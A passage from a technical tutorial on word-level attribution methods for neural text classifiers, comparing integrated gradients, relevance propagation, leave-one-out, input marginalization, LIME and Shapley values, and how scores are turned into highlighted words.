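| Measured effect of each word | −4 | −2 | 0 | −6 |

With a zero baseline and a single step, the procedure above is gradient times input. More steps bring the scores closer to the exact integral. In the example, the scores from m steps add up to −2 − 4/m, so it takes 40 steps to come within 5% of the correct total of −2. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough for that accuracy, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

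Using many more steps may not improve the ranking of the tokens. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) applied the method to a BERT sentiment classifier, and increasing the steps from 50 to 250 reduced the error in the total from 0.304 to 0.055. But masking the top-scoring 20% of tokens lowered the probability of the predicted class by almost the same amount, 0.345 with 50 steps and 0.352 with 250.

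### Completeness does not settle the division

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means the scores add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline. In the example, z is 0 at the baseline and −2 for the text, which matches the sum of the integrated gradients scores, −2 + 0 + 0. The gradient times input scores add up to −6, so they don't satisfy completeness.

Completeness guarantees that if a text and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. This rules out the failure with f. When several words differ from the baseline, completeness does not guarantee each of them a nonzero score, so "good" can get 0.

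Many divisions of the same total satisfy completeness. If the path fully adds "not" before "good", "not" gets 0 because the text has no sentiment yet, and "good" gets −2 because it is negated. In the opposite order, "good" gets +2 and "not" gets −4. Both pairs add up to −2, as does the straight-line result.

Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives two features the same score when they play the same role in the function and have the same values in both the input and the baseline. Averaging over all orders of arrival, the idea behind Shapley values, also has this property and happens to give the same scores here. This is a sensible way to choose among paths, but it is a convention for dividing credit and provides no evidence about how the classifier combines the words.

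### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's output is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as parts of the output for the actual input. For text, they use zero vectors, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

Enguehard objects that the zero vector, which often serves as the embedding of the padding token, could lie close to a word with a specific meaning. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem in images. If black pixels have the value 0, multiplying by the input can never highlight a black ball. Enguehard prefers the mask token, which models like BERT learn to treat as a stand-in for any word during their initial training. Switching from padding to mask tokens greatly improved integrated gradients in his tests. But *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* notes that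 the mask token doesn't appear during fine-tuning, the later training on the classification task.

The choice of baseline affects the scores even when the prediction at the baseline is neutral. Suppose the example classifier had a mask token with embedding (0, 0.5), a slight negation. Three masks have no sentiment, so z = 0, as for three zero vectors. Integrated gradients from this baseline give −1 for "not", −2 for "good" and +1 for "film". The total is still −2, but "good" now has the largest score in magnitude, and "film" has a positive score because it negates less than a mask. Each set of scores correctly attributes the change in z from its own baseline, so an explanation should state which baseline it uses.

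### Paths designed for text

Halfway between "not" and a zero vector there is no word. The classifier never saw such embeddings in training, so its gradients there may not reflect how it handles real text. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays near actual words:

1. Starting from the original word, look up its nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
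2. Choose one as an anchor. In the "greedy" version this is the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment in the next step.
3. Adjust the anchor's coordinates so that each one lies between the original word's value and the baseline's. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points, then add up the gradient times the change in embedding over all the steps.

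Because each coordinate moves in only one direction, the sum approximates an integral and the method still satisfies completeness. For a DistilBERT classifier of film-review sentences, the average distance from a path point to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. Sanyal and Ren report better results than integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

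That advantage seems to have depended on the baseline. When Enguehard used the mask token as the baseline, with the same models, datasets and measures, ordinary integrated gradients beat the greedy discretized version in 26 of 27 comparisons. This counts against the idea that staying close to real words matters most. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) have since proposed another path near real words in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*. They report better results than existing methods on almost all measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

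Enguehard argues that when all words move at once, the intermediate sentences can mean something quite different from the original. Sequential integrated gradients therefore moves each word in turn from the mask token's embedding to its own, while the other words keep their original embeddings. It then divides all the scores by a common factor.

For each word, the integral before the final division equals the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. With zero vectors in place of masks, the integrals in the example are −4, −2 and 0, which are the measured effects of deleting each word. Ancona and colleagues had already written the effect of removing a single feature as an integral of this kind.

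A program that needs only one score per word can therefore skip the gradients, mask each word in turn and run the classifier once per word. Dividing by a common factor does not change the ranking. Skipping the gradients would save a lot of time, since the gradient version took about five days to process 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT on one graphics processor.

Sequential integrated gradients did best in most of Enguehard's comparisons. But the comparisons measured how the prediction changed when the highest- or lowest-scoring 20% of words were masked, which is close to what the method itself calculates. The results show that the effects of masking single words help predict the effects of masking several, but not that gradients along this path reveal something masking can't.

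### From a vector to one number

A gradient has one entry per embedding dimension, often several hundred, and the user has to reduce them to one score. The common choices give different results for the gradient (−1, −4):

| Reduction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 1 + 4 | 5 |
| L2 norm | √(1 + 16) | 4.12 |
| Mean | (−1 − 4) / 2 | −2.5 |
| Dot product with the embedding | depends on the word | −4, −2 or 0 |

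The L2 norm is the gradient norm defined above. The L1 norm gives more weight than the L2 norm to gradients spread over many dimensions. For example, the gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 5 and 7.

The mean is hard to justify because it measures, up to a constant factor, the effect of raising every embedding coordinate by the same amount, which no change to the text does. Large positive and negative entries also cancel, so a very sensitive token can score near zero. When *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* tested these choices on cues planted in the data of BERT classifiers, the two norms did equally well and the mean did badly.

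Integrated gradients keep completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output, only if each word's score is the sum over its dimensions. The toolkit of Wallace and colleagues takes the L2 norm instead, as it does for all its gradient methods, so its scores have no sign and lose completeness. A word whose dimensions contribute +3 and −3 gets 0 from the sum and about 4.2 from the norm. Two programs whose scores are both labeled "integrated gradients" can therefore highlight different words.

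### Which output to explain

With two classes and a single logit z, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z. For "not good film", this factor is about 0.105 for every token, so the token ranking is the same whether the gradient is taken of the logit or the probability, both by gradient norm and by gradient times input. If the user picks the probability of "negative" instead, every gradient-times-input score changes sign.

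Integrated gradients differ because the factor changes along the path. With the probability as the target, "not" gets about −0.42 and "good" about +0.03. The contributions from the two halves of the path no longer cancel because the probability changes less with the logit near the end, where the classifier is more confident. Consistent with this, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* found that switching from logits to probabilities changed the results only for integrated gradients.

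The same factor makes the gradient tiny when a prediction is confident, much like the flat loss in the HotFlip example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing predictions back to training documents, shows that the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. At p = 0.999, this makes the gradient a thousand times smaller. The shrinkage makes scores from different texts hard to compare and can push all of them below a fixed threshold. The gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), does not contain the factor.

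With more than two classes, the choice affects the ranking as well. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the gradient of the probability of class c is

∇p_c = p_c (∇z_c − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ)

The gradient of the log-probability of class c depends on how the logit of class c changes relative to a weighted average of the changes in all the logits, while the gradient of a single logit doesn't include this comparison.

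This matters because softmax uses only the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes no prediction and no loss, yet can change the gradient of each logit arbitrarily. If the classifier in the example has two logits, z for "positive" and 0 for "negative", adding 4n to both leaves the probabilities the same but changes the gradient of the "positive" logit to (−1, 0). Gradient times input for "not" goes from −4 to 0, and its integrated gradients score goes from −2 to +2. The difference between the two logits is still z, so explanations of the difference do not change.

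Ordinary training is not designed to add such a function, and the gradients of single logits often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that these gradients partly reflect what typical inputs of a class look like, and their experiments with image classifiers support this. If the same holds for text, explaining a single logit could highlight words typical of sports news in general, when the user wants to know why the classifier chose sports over business.

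Adding a constant to a logit does not change its gradient, but it does change the scores from methods that divide up the logit's value. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) found an example of this in GPT-2, described in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. GPT-2's logits for the correct next word are around −100, and a relevance method's scores must add up to the logit. The scores therefore mostly reflect the arbitrary offset, which reverses the highlights. Their total was negative in 99.5% of examples.

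Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average of all the logits from the target logit, or use the difference between two logits when there is a natural alternative answer. They tested the scores by removing the most relevant tokens first, and then the least relevant first. The scores ranked tokens in the right direction, rather than in reverse, in only 6% of sentences with the raw logit and 99% with the centred logit, compared with 50% by chance.

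In a two-class model, the centred logit is half the difference between the logits, so both give the same ranking. With ten topics, the rankings can differ, because the centred logit for "sports" compares it with the average topic, while the logit difference compares it with one chosen rival. For most users the rival is the more natural comparison, especially when the predicted topic scored only slightly higher than another. A binary model with one logit needs no correction, because that logit is already the log-odds.

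### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the target output backwards through the network as relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to its value, until the relevance reaches the tokens. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the derivative f′(z) at every nonlinearity f. The two are the same for ReLU, so this version reduces to gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

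These methods lack implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. Ordinary gradients meet this requirement because of the chain rule, and integrated gradients also meet it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that scores without this property may reflect the network's architecture as well as the function it computes.

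The example classifier can show the failure. Suppose the rule splits the relevance of a sum in proportion to its terms and gives each factor of a product half. The formulas s(1 − 2n) and s − 2sn are equal, and both start with a relevance of −2:

- In s(1 − 2n), the two factors get −1 each. "Good" gets −1. The other factor is the sum of 1 and −2, so the constant gets +1 and "not" gets −2.
- In s − 2sn, the terms are 2 and −4. "Good" gets 2 from the first term and −2 from the second, for a total of 0, and "not" gets −2.

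"Good" gets −1 or 0 depending on how the programmer wrote the formula. The choice of rules matters a lot in transformers, which contain many products because attention multiplies weights by values. Chen and colleagues object that different rules give different scores, and that there is no way to tell what a score means or which rule is better.

Current versions add rules for the parts of a transformer that the original method did not cover. AttnLRP has rules for both the attention weights and their product with the values, while the CP-LRP variant treats the weights as fixed. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the attention-aware version as the input times a modified gradient, so it needs only one backward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early transformer implementations passed no relevance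 through the feed-forward blocks, a main component of the architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules to the graph of operations that standard software records during the forward pass, so each architecture does not need its own version.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) also corrects for the flat attention function that can make HotFlip underestimate the effect of a swap. It compares two inputs and replaces the softmax derivative with the exact average slope between them. Suppose an attention weight in a two-token text rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The score behind the weight rises by about 4.6, so the average slope is 0.49/4.6, or about 0.107. The ordinary derivative at the end point is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, which is less than a tenth of the average slope.

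## Scores computed by actually removing or replacing words

Gradient methods estimate the effect of changing a word. A program can instead make the change, run the classifier again and record the difference in output as a substitution score. This avoids the linear approximation and works even when the user can only query the classifier over the internet. Madsen and colleagues note in their survey that Shapley-based scores, for example, need only the model's outputs.

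These methods take more forward passes. They also raise a new problem, because a text with a word missing may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each word in turn. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the score of word i as

scoreᵢ = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

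where f(y | x) is the probability of the predicted label y and x₋ᵢ is the text without word i. A text of n words takes n + 1 forward passes, including one for the original.

With the logit z as the target output, the scores for "not good film" are the effects given earlier: −4 for "not", −2 for "good" and 0 for "film".

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) scores a word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word is removed. This score can also identify words that mislead a classifier. In the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83 because the correct label became more likely without it.

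Relative changes in loss are hard to compare between classifiers. If deleting a word lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.69, a relative change of about 68. If the probability starts at 0.8, a drop to 0.5 gives a relative change of about 2. This may partly explain why "masterpiece" scored 104 for the most accurate of the three networks and 3.3 for the least accurate.

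Leave-one-out can also miss words that duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for a confident prediction, deleting just one barely changes the prediction, so both score near 0.

### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

Software often replaces the word with a placeholder, such as a padding token, instead of deleting it. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, show that the placeholder itself can affect the prediction. Their classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma, which carries no sentiment, with a padding token lowered the probability to 0.890.

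Their alternative, input marginalization, computes the average prediction over plausible replacements:

1. Mask the token and use BERT to compute how likely each word piece in the vocabulary is at that position.
2. Put each candidate into the text and run the classifier.
3. Average the resulting class probabilities, weighted by the likelihood of each candidate.
4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction.

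Suppose a language model fills the gap in "not ___ film" with either "good" or "bad", each with a likelihood of 50%. The classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.12 with "good" and 0.88 with "bad", so the average is 0.5 and its log-odds are 0. "Good" then scores −2, the same as with deletion. If the language model instead gives "good" a likelihood of 90%, the average is about 0.20, its log-odds are −1.42, and the score shrinks to −0.58, even though the classifier and the text are the same. A word that the context makes predictable therefore gets a small score, even if the classifier relies on it.

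The choice of language model also affects the scores in practice. In one set of examples, "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631 with ordinary BERT. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321, presumably because the model now assigned these words higher probability. On average, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with the padding token. This is evidence of plausibility, since the tags record how people judge the words.

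BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so trying all of them for every token takes a lot of computation. Keeping only candidates with a likelihood above 1 in 100,000 left an average of 791 per token, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. Raising the threshold to 1 in 1,000 left only 33 candidates, and the correlation was still 0.993.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to models that generate text. A prompt token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability given the full prompt and its probability with that token averaged out over the vocabulary. The model under study also supplies the likelihoods of the alternative tokens, so the method needs no second language model.

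Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace several tokens at a time. Their method is also for generative models, and it explains the choice of the next token:

1. Give every token in the prompt a random initial score.
2. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with predictions from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.
3. Measure how far the probability of the original next token falls.
4. If it falls, raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the scores of the others by the same amount. If it rises, do the reverse.
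5. Repeat until the model still has the original next token among its top three predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

A run took between 108 and 364 steps on average, depending on the model. Zhao and Shan averaged three runs to reduce the effect of the random choices. Random replacement words increased the average to thousands of steps without consistently improving the scores. A version for classifiers would track the probability of the predicted label instead.

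### LIME and Shapley values

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the classifier near one text with a linear model. LIME makes many copies of the text with random sets of words removed and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear regression to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each variable in the regression is 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is absent, and its coefficient is that word's attribution score. The user limits how many words can have a nonzero score, and all occurrences of a word share one score.

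The weighting strongly affects the scores. If all eight subsets of "not good film" count equally, the regression gives −2 for "not" and 0 for the other two words. If each missing word divides a copy's weight by three, the scores are −3, −1 and 0. As the weight concentrates on copies with at most one word missing, the scores approach the leave-one-out values of −4, −2 and 0.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the text, and they suggest reporting how well the regression fits. Random sampling is another source of error. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME explanations involve uncertainty that users should not overlook. Running LIME again with a different random seed is an easy way to check for sampling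 noise.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that one particular weighting makes the regression produce Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. They call this version Kernel SHAP. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words and f(S) is the output for a text containing only those words. An equivalent procedure is to add the words one at a time, record how much each one changes the output, and average over all possible orders.

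Take "not good film", the example from the discussion of completeness. If "not" is added before "good", "not" gets 0 and "good" gets −2. If "good" is added first, it gets +2 and "not" gets −4. The averages are −2 for "not" and 0 for "good", and "film" gets 0 in every order.

Shapley values differ from leave-one-out scores in how they treat the part of the output that depends on both words. The logit, s − 2sn, is the sum of 2 from "good" alone and −4 from "not" and "good" together. Deleting either word removes the whole −4, so leave-one-out counts it twice. It gives "not" −4 and "good" 2 − 4 = −2, for a total of −6. Shapley values split the −4 equally, which gives "not" −2 and "good" 2 − 2 = 0, for a total of −2.

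Leave-one-out therefore measures effects, while Shapley values divide the output into shares.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output, absent features get a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution in every context. The proof assumes that the output for a text with missing words is already defined. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output given the words that remain, but in practice they often approximate it by treating the features as independent, which is far from true of words in a sentence.

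### The cost compared with HotFlip

The table shows roughly how many forward passes of the classifier each method needs for a text of 20 tokens.

| Method | Tokens changed at a time | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip estimate | none | 1, plus 1 backward pass |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 21 |
| Input marginalization | 1 | about 660 or 15,800, depending on the threshold |
| LIME | a random set | 5,000 in an example by Ribeiro and colleagues |
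| Exact Shapley values | every possible set | 1,048,576 |

Computing exact Shapley values takes twice as many passes for each extra token, so programs estimate them from a sample of token sets. Leave-one-out is fast enough for most uses, especially as a program can process the altered texts in parallel. HotFlip's advantage is greatest when there are many possible replacements, because its single backward pass covers the whole vocabulary.

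Even with a large compute budget, gradient-based estimates may be a poor guide to which words to remove together. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared several ways of searching for either the fewest words that preserve the prediction or a few words whose removal lowers the predicted probability. One search used the HotFlip approximation to decide which words to keep, and another tried random sets.

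Each method could use about 1,000 forward and backward passes per text. In the main results, which covered BERT classifiers on five datasets, random search beat the HotFlip-style search in 19 of 20 comparisons. The best method overall was a search that made small random changes and kept those that measurably helped.

### The response to a text with gaps

A measured change can still be misleading, as in the example of the comma replaced by a padding token. Researchers call an altered text out of distribution if it differs from the kind of text in the classifier's training data. A common objection is that the measured change then reflects both the importance of the missing word and the oddness of the text.

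Hase and colleagues think this objection needs a stronger argument. They point out that, for a given trained model, replacing the word certainly caused the change. They object instead that the model's response to an unfamiliar text depends on things it did not learn from the data, such as its random initial weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned, so they will misread a score that partly reflects these other factors.

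Their example is a BERT classifier trained to label the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Suppose two such classifiers both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.9 and the second gives it 0.3. "Good" then scores 0.05 in the first classifier and 0.65 in the second, even though they learned the same thing about the word.

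Hase and colleagues also tested which form of removal disturbs classifiers least. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how accurately BERT and RoBERTa classified sentiment and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the tokens with mask tokens or blocked attention to them. On sentiment, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.7 points lower with the tokens cut from the text than with attention to them blocked.

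Kim and colleagues' method, which averages over BERT's suggestions, was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. That is surprising for a method designed to avoid unfamiliar texts. One likely reason is that BERT has little context when most of the tokens are missing. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how unusual a text is. If BERT fills a gap in a positive review with "dull", the classifier may change its prediction because of the new word, even though the text is normal.

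Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured more directly how odd the altered texts were. They used two versions of the language model Gemma-2b as sentiment classifiers, one fine-tuned on the task and the other a general instruction-tuned model. They counted a text as out of distribution if the classifier's model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of a sample of 200 original sentences. They used three attribution methods to choose which tokens to change, and the results are averages over changing 10% to 50% of the tokens.

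| Change to the chosen tokens | Out of distribution, instruction-tuned | Out of distribution, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 1–2% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Attention blocked | 63–81% | about 0% |
| Tokens erased | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Fluent rewriting by another model | 1–11% | 0–2% |

For the instruction-tuned model, fluent rewriting produced out-of-distribution texts in about 4% of cases on average. Placeholders are therefore a poor choice for explaining a general-purpose model used as a classifier.

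The low numbers for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise odd text. The fine-tuned model may therefore have failed to recognise the text as odd, even though the oddness could still have affected its predictions. Hase and colleagues also found their large differences in accuracy in fine-tuned classifiers.

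Unnatural text should be a bigger problem for Shapley values than for leave-one-out. The Shapley formula gives each set size the same total weight, so in a 20-word text, half the weight in each word's score goes to cases where the word is added to fewer than 10 others. Many of these texts are fragments that no reviewer would write.

### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same. They estimated importance with gradient times input and reported that this selected the same words as actually deleting words to measure importance. They used beam search to help find the shortest possible reduced input.

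The remaining words often made no sense, even though they should be the ones that matter most. A question-answering network gave the same correct answer when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the networks for question answering, sentence pairs and questions about images needed only 1.5 to 2.3 words to keep their predictions.

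When people were given the reduced questions, their score on question answering fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on questions about images fell from 76% to 41%. When asked to choose between the reduced texts and equally short texts made by random deletion, people showed little consistent preference.

Feng and colleagues point to overconfidence, since training never taught the networks to assign low confidence to such fragments. Leave-one-out scores can look sensible for the same networks because these scores measure differences near the original text. In the example classifier, subtracting 1 from every logit leaves all the leave-one-out scores unchanged. But input reduction can now shorten "not good film" to "not good", then to "not", and finally to nothing. The empty text has z = −1, so the classifier still labels it "negative", with a probability of 0.73.

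The fragments can still reveal how a model behaves. The first word that input reduction removed from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos", although the passage also said where the other team practised. The text was still close to normal at that point, so the model did seem to be making little use of the team's name. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the final fragment showed that "in downtown" was enough for a model to label a name as a location. Later steps should be interpreted more cautiously, because each removal makes the text less like the training data.

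### Training on gaps or filling them

One remedy is to also train the classifier on texts with missing tokens. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also removed most of the differences between mask tokens, zero vectors and the other removal methods they tested.

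Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned their networks to be uncertain about the fragments that input reduction produced. Accuracy hardly changed, and the reduced questions in question answering grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0. For sentence pairs, the average rose only from 1.5 to 2.2 words, so the problem remained.

Both training methods should discourage confident predictions from words like "did", although one teaches the original label for an incomplete text and the other teaches uncertainty. With the first method, a random fragment that contains no useful evidence will appear with different labels in the training data, so the best a classifier can do is predict how common each label is.

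*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained from the start to restore masked tokens in texts with varying amounts of masking. A mask token is therefore already a familiar sign that a position contains no information. A classifier built on such a model could lose this advantage if it is fine-tuned only on complete texts. Retraining a classifier on masked text also can't help explain one already in use, because the retrained model may make its decisions differently.

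For an existing classifier, the other option is to fill the gaps with fluent text, as input marginalization and ReAGent do. The score then compares the original word with its replacement, so it depends on which replacement is used. In "not good film", deleting "good" raises z by 2, but replacing it with "bad" raises z by 4. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's rewriting model has this effect because it is designed to produce a text with a different label. An explanation based on fluent replacements should therefore also include the replacements used.

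## Choosing which words to highlight

Software turns attribution scores into coloured words in several steps:

1. Drop tokens that should not compete for a highlight.
2. Decide what to do with negative scores.
3. Merge the scores of word pieces into one score per word.
4. Normalise the scores, which means putting them on a common scale.
5. Colour the words that pass a threshold.

Each step can change the highlighted words even if the classifier, the text and the attribution method stay the same.

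### Tokens to leave out

Models add tokens to the text, such as a marker at the start or padding at the end, and these can have very high scores. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced which input tokens drive the neurons inside a language model. In the later layers, most of the attribution went to the start marker, so they left that marker out.

Removing the start marker before normalisation rather than after can change which words are highlighted. Suppose the marker scores 6, "good" scores 3 and "film" scores 1. The share for "good" is 0.75 if the marker is removed before normalisation and 0.3 if it is removed after, so a cut-off of 0.5 highlights "good" only in the first case.

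It is less clear whether to drop punctuation. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models answering multiple-choice questions, keeps only tokens that contain a letter or digit and come from the question or the answer options. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, found that punctuation made up roughly 10% of the tokens that gradient times input and integrated gradients ranked in the top four. They doubt that their classifier used full stops as a cue, since nearly every text in the dataset had two. But a spam filter could well rely on exclamation marks, and dropping punctuation would then hide the tokens that explain its prediction.

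Placeholder tokens can also be worth highlighting. Rodriguez Perez (2023), in *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace*, trained a classifier to flag online advertisements that might involve trafficking, with a placeholder in the text for each phone number. The placeholder contributed strongly to positive predictions. The training labels came from an automatic rule that looked partly for several phone numbers, and the classifier had learned that rule. A program that discarded every special token would have hidden this.

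### Negative scores

For the text "not good film", gradient times input gives the three words scores of −4, −2 and 0 for the logit z, which measures support for "positive". The classifier chose "negative", so a user who wants to know why should compute scores for −z instead, which are 4, 2 and 0. Software that computes scores for z and discards the negative ones would highlight nothing.

When the target output matches the predicted label, a word with a negative score worked against that label. Software can show such words in a second colour, discard them, or take the absolute values of the scores. Taking absolute values is the riskiest choice. For example, with the slightly negating mask token from the discussion of baselines, integrated gradients for −z are 1 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1 for "film", so absolute values would make "film" look as supportive of the label as "not".

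### Merging word pieces

Suppose a tokenizer splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", which score 0.2 each, and "slow" scores 0.3. Summing the token scores gives "joyless" 0.4 and ranks it above "slow", while taking their mean or maximum gives it 0.2 and ranks it below.

Summing the scores of a word's pieces suits methods whose scores add up to the output. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums SHAP values for this reason. Gradient norms are never negative and are not parts of a total, so summing them mainly raises the scores of words that were split. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) takes the maximum, which avoids this problem but ignores pieces with opposing scores. For example, if two pieces score −0.3 and 0.5, the maximum is 0.5 and the sum is 0.2. For leave-one-out, the simplest solution is to delete the whole word, which leaves no piece scores to merge.

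The choice does not always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) merged the scores of all the tokens in each worked example of a prompt, and the overall trend was the same whether it used the sum or the maximum. But that trend comes from averages over many prompts, while a highlight depends on the scores in one text.

Merging also loses some detail. In an example from *DePass* (2025), the tokenizer splits "Catalonia" into "Catal" and "onia". The paper suggests that a high score on one piece can show that it triggered the model's memory of the word.

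One can also merge words into phrases. Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 two-word phrases such as "the ships". The plain gradient put the noun among its top four tokens in 1,951 of them. In almost half of those, gradient times input selected "the" or another determiner. Highlighting the whole phrase removes this difference, which probably meant little in their task. Highlighting all of "not good" would be a bad idea, because a user needs to know which word the score belongs to. Summing over phrases also gives longer phrases higher scores simply because they contain more tokens, as Rodriguez Perez observed.

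### Normalisation

The usual methods divide every score by the sum of the absolute scores, by the largest absolute score, or by the length of the list of scores as a vector (the square root of the sum of squares). For scores of 4, 2 and 0, the results are:

| Divide by | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (6) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Largest score (4) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vector length (4.47) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |

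A cut-off of 0.4 highlights only "not" in the first row, and both "not" and "good" in the other two rows. A published cut-off therefore means little unless the normalisation is also given.

Taking absolute values before summing keeps positive and negative scores from canceling. Scores of 5 and −4 have a signed total of 1, so dividing each score by that total would give "shares" of 500% and −400%.

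Dividing each score by the largest in its text gives the top word full colour even in texts where no word matters much. Dividing by the largest score across a set of texts avoids this. Arora and colleagues do this for some of their scores, which they convert to whole numbers from −10 to 10. *DePass* reports both normalised scores and raw scores, which add up to the output logit, so readers can see how large the effects were.

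Some normalisations discard the magnitude of a token's attributions. Rodriguez Perez's formula sums a token's integrated gradients over its embedding dimensions and divides by the length of the vector of those gradients. As written, it gives a token with contributions of (0.01, 0.01) the same score, 1.41, as one with (1, 1).

### The threshold rules

| Rule | What it highlights | In a longer text | Can it highlight nothing? |
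|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | Scores above a set value | Fewer words pass if scores sum to 1 | Yes |
| Fixed number | The k highest scores | The same number of words | No |
| Fixed share | For example, the top 10% of tokens | Proportionally more words | No |
| Above the mean | Scores above the text's own average | Usually more words | Only if all scores are equal |
| Dataset quantile | For example, the top 1% of scores in a whole set of texts | Fewer words pass if scores sum to 1 | Yes |
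| Local peaks | Scores above both neighbours and above the mean | Usually more words | Rarely |

Multiplying all the scores in a text by the same number changes their size but not their order or how they compare with the mean. Normalisation therefore affects which words are highlighted only when the cut-off is a fixed value or a dataset quantile, though it also affects the shade of the colours.

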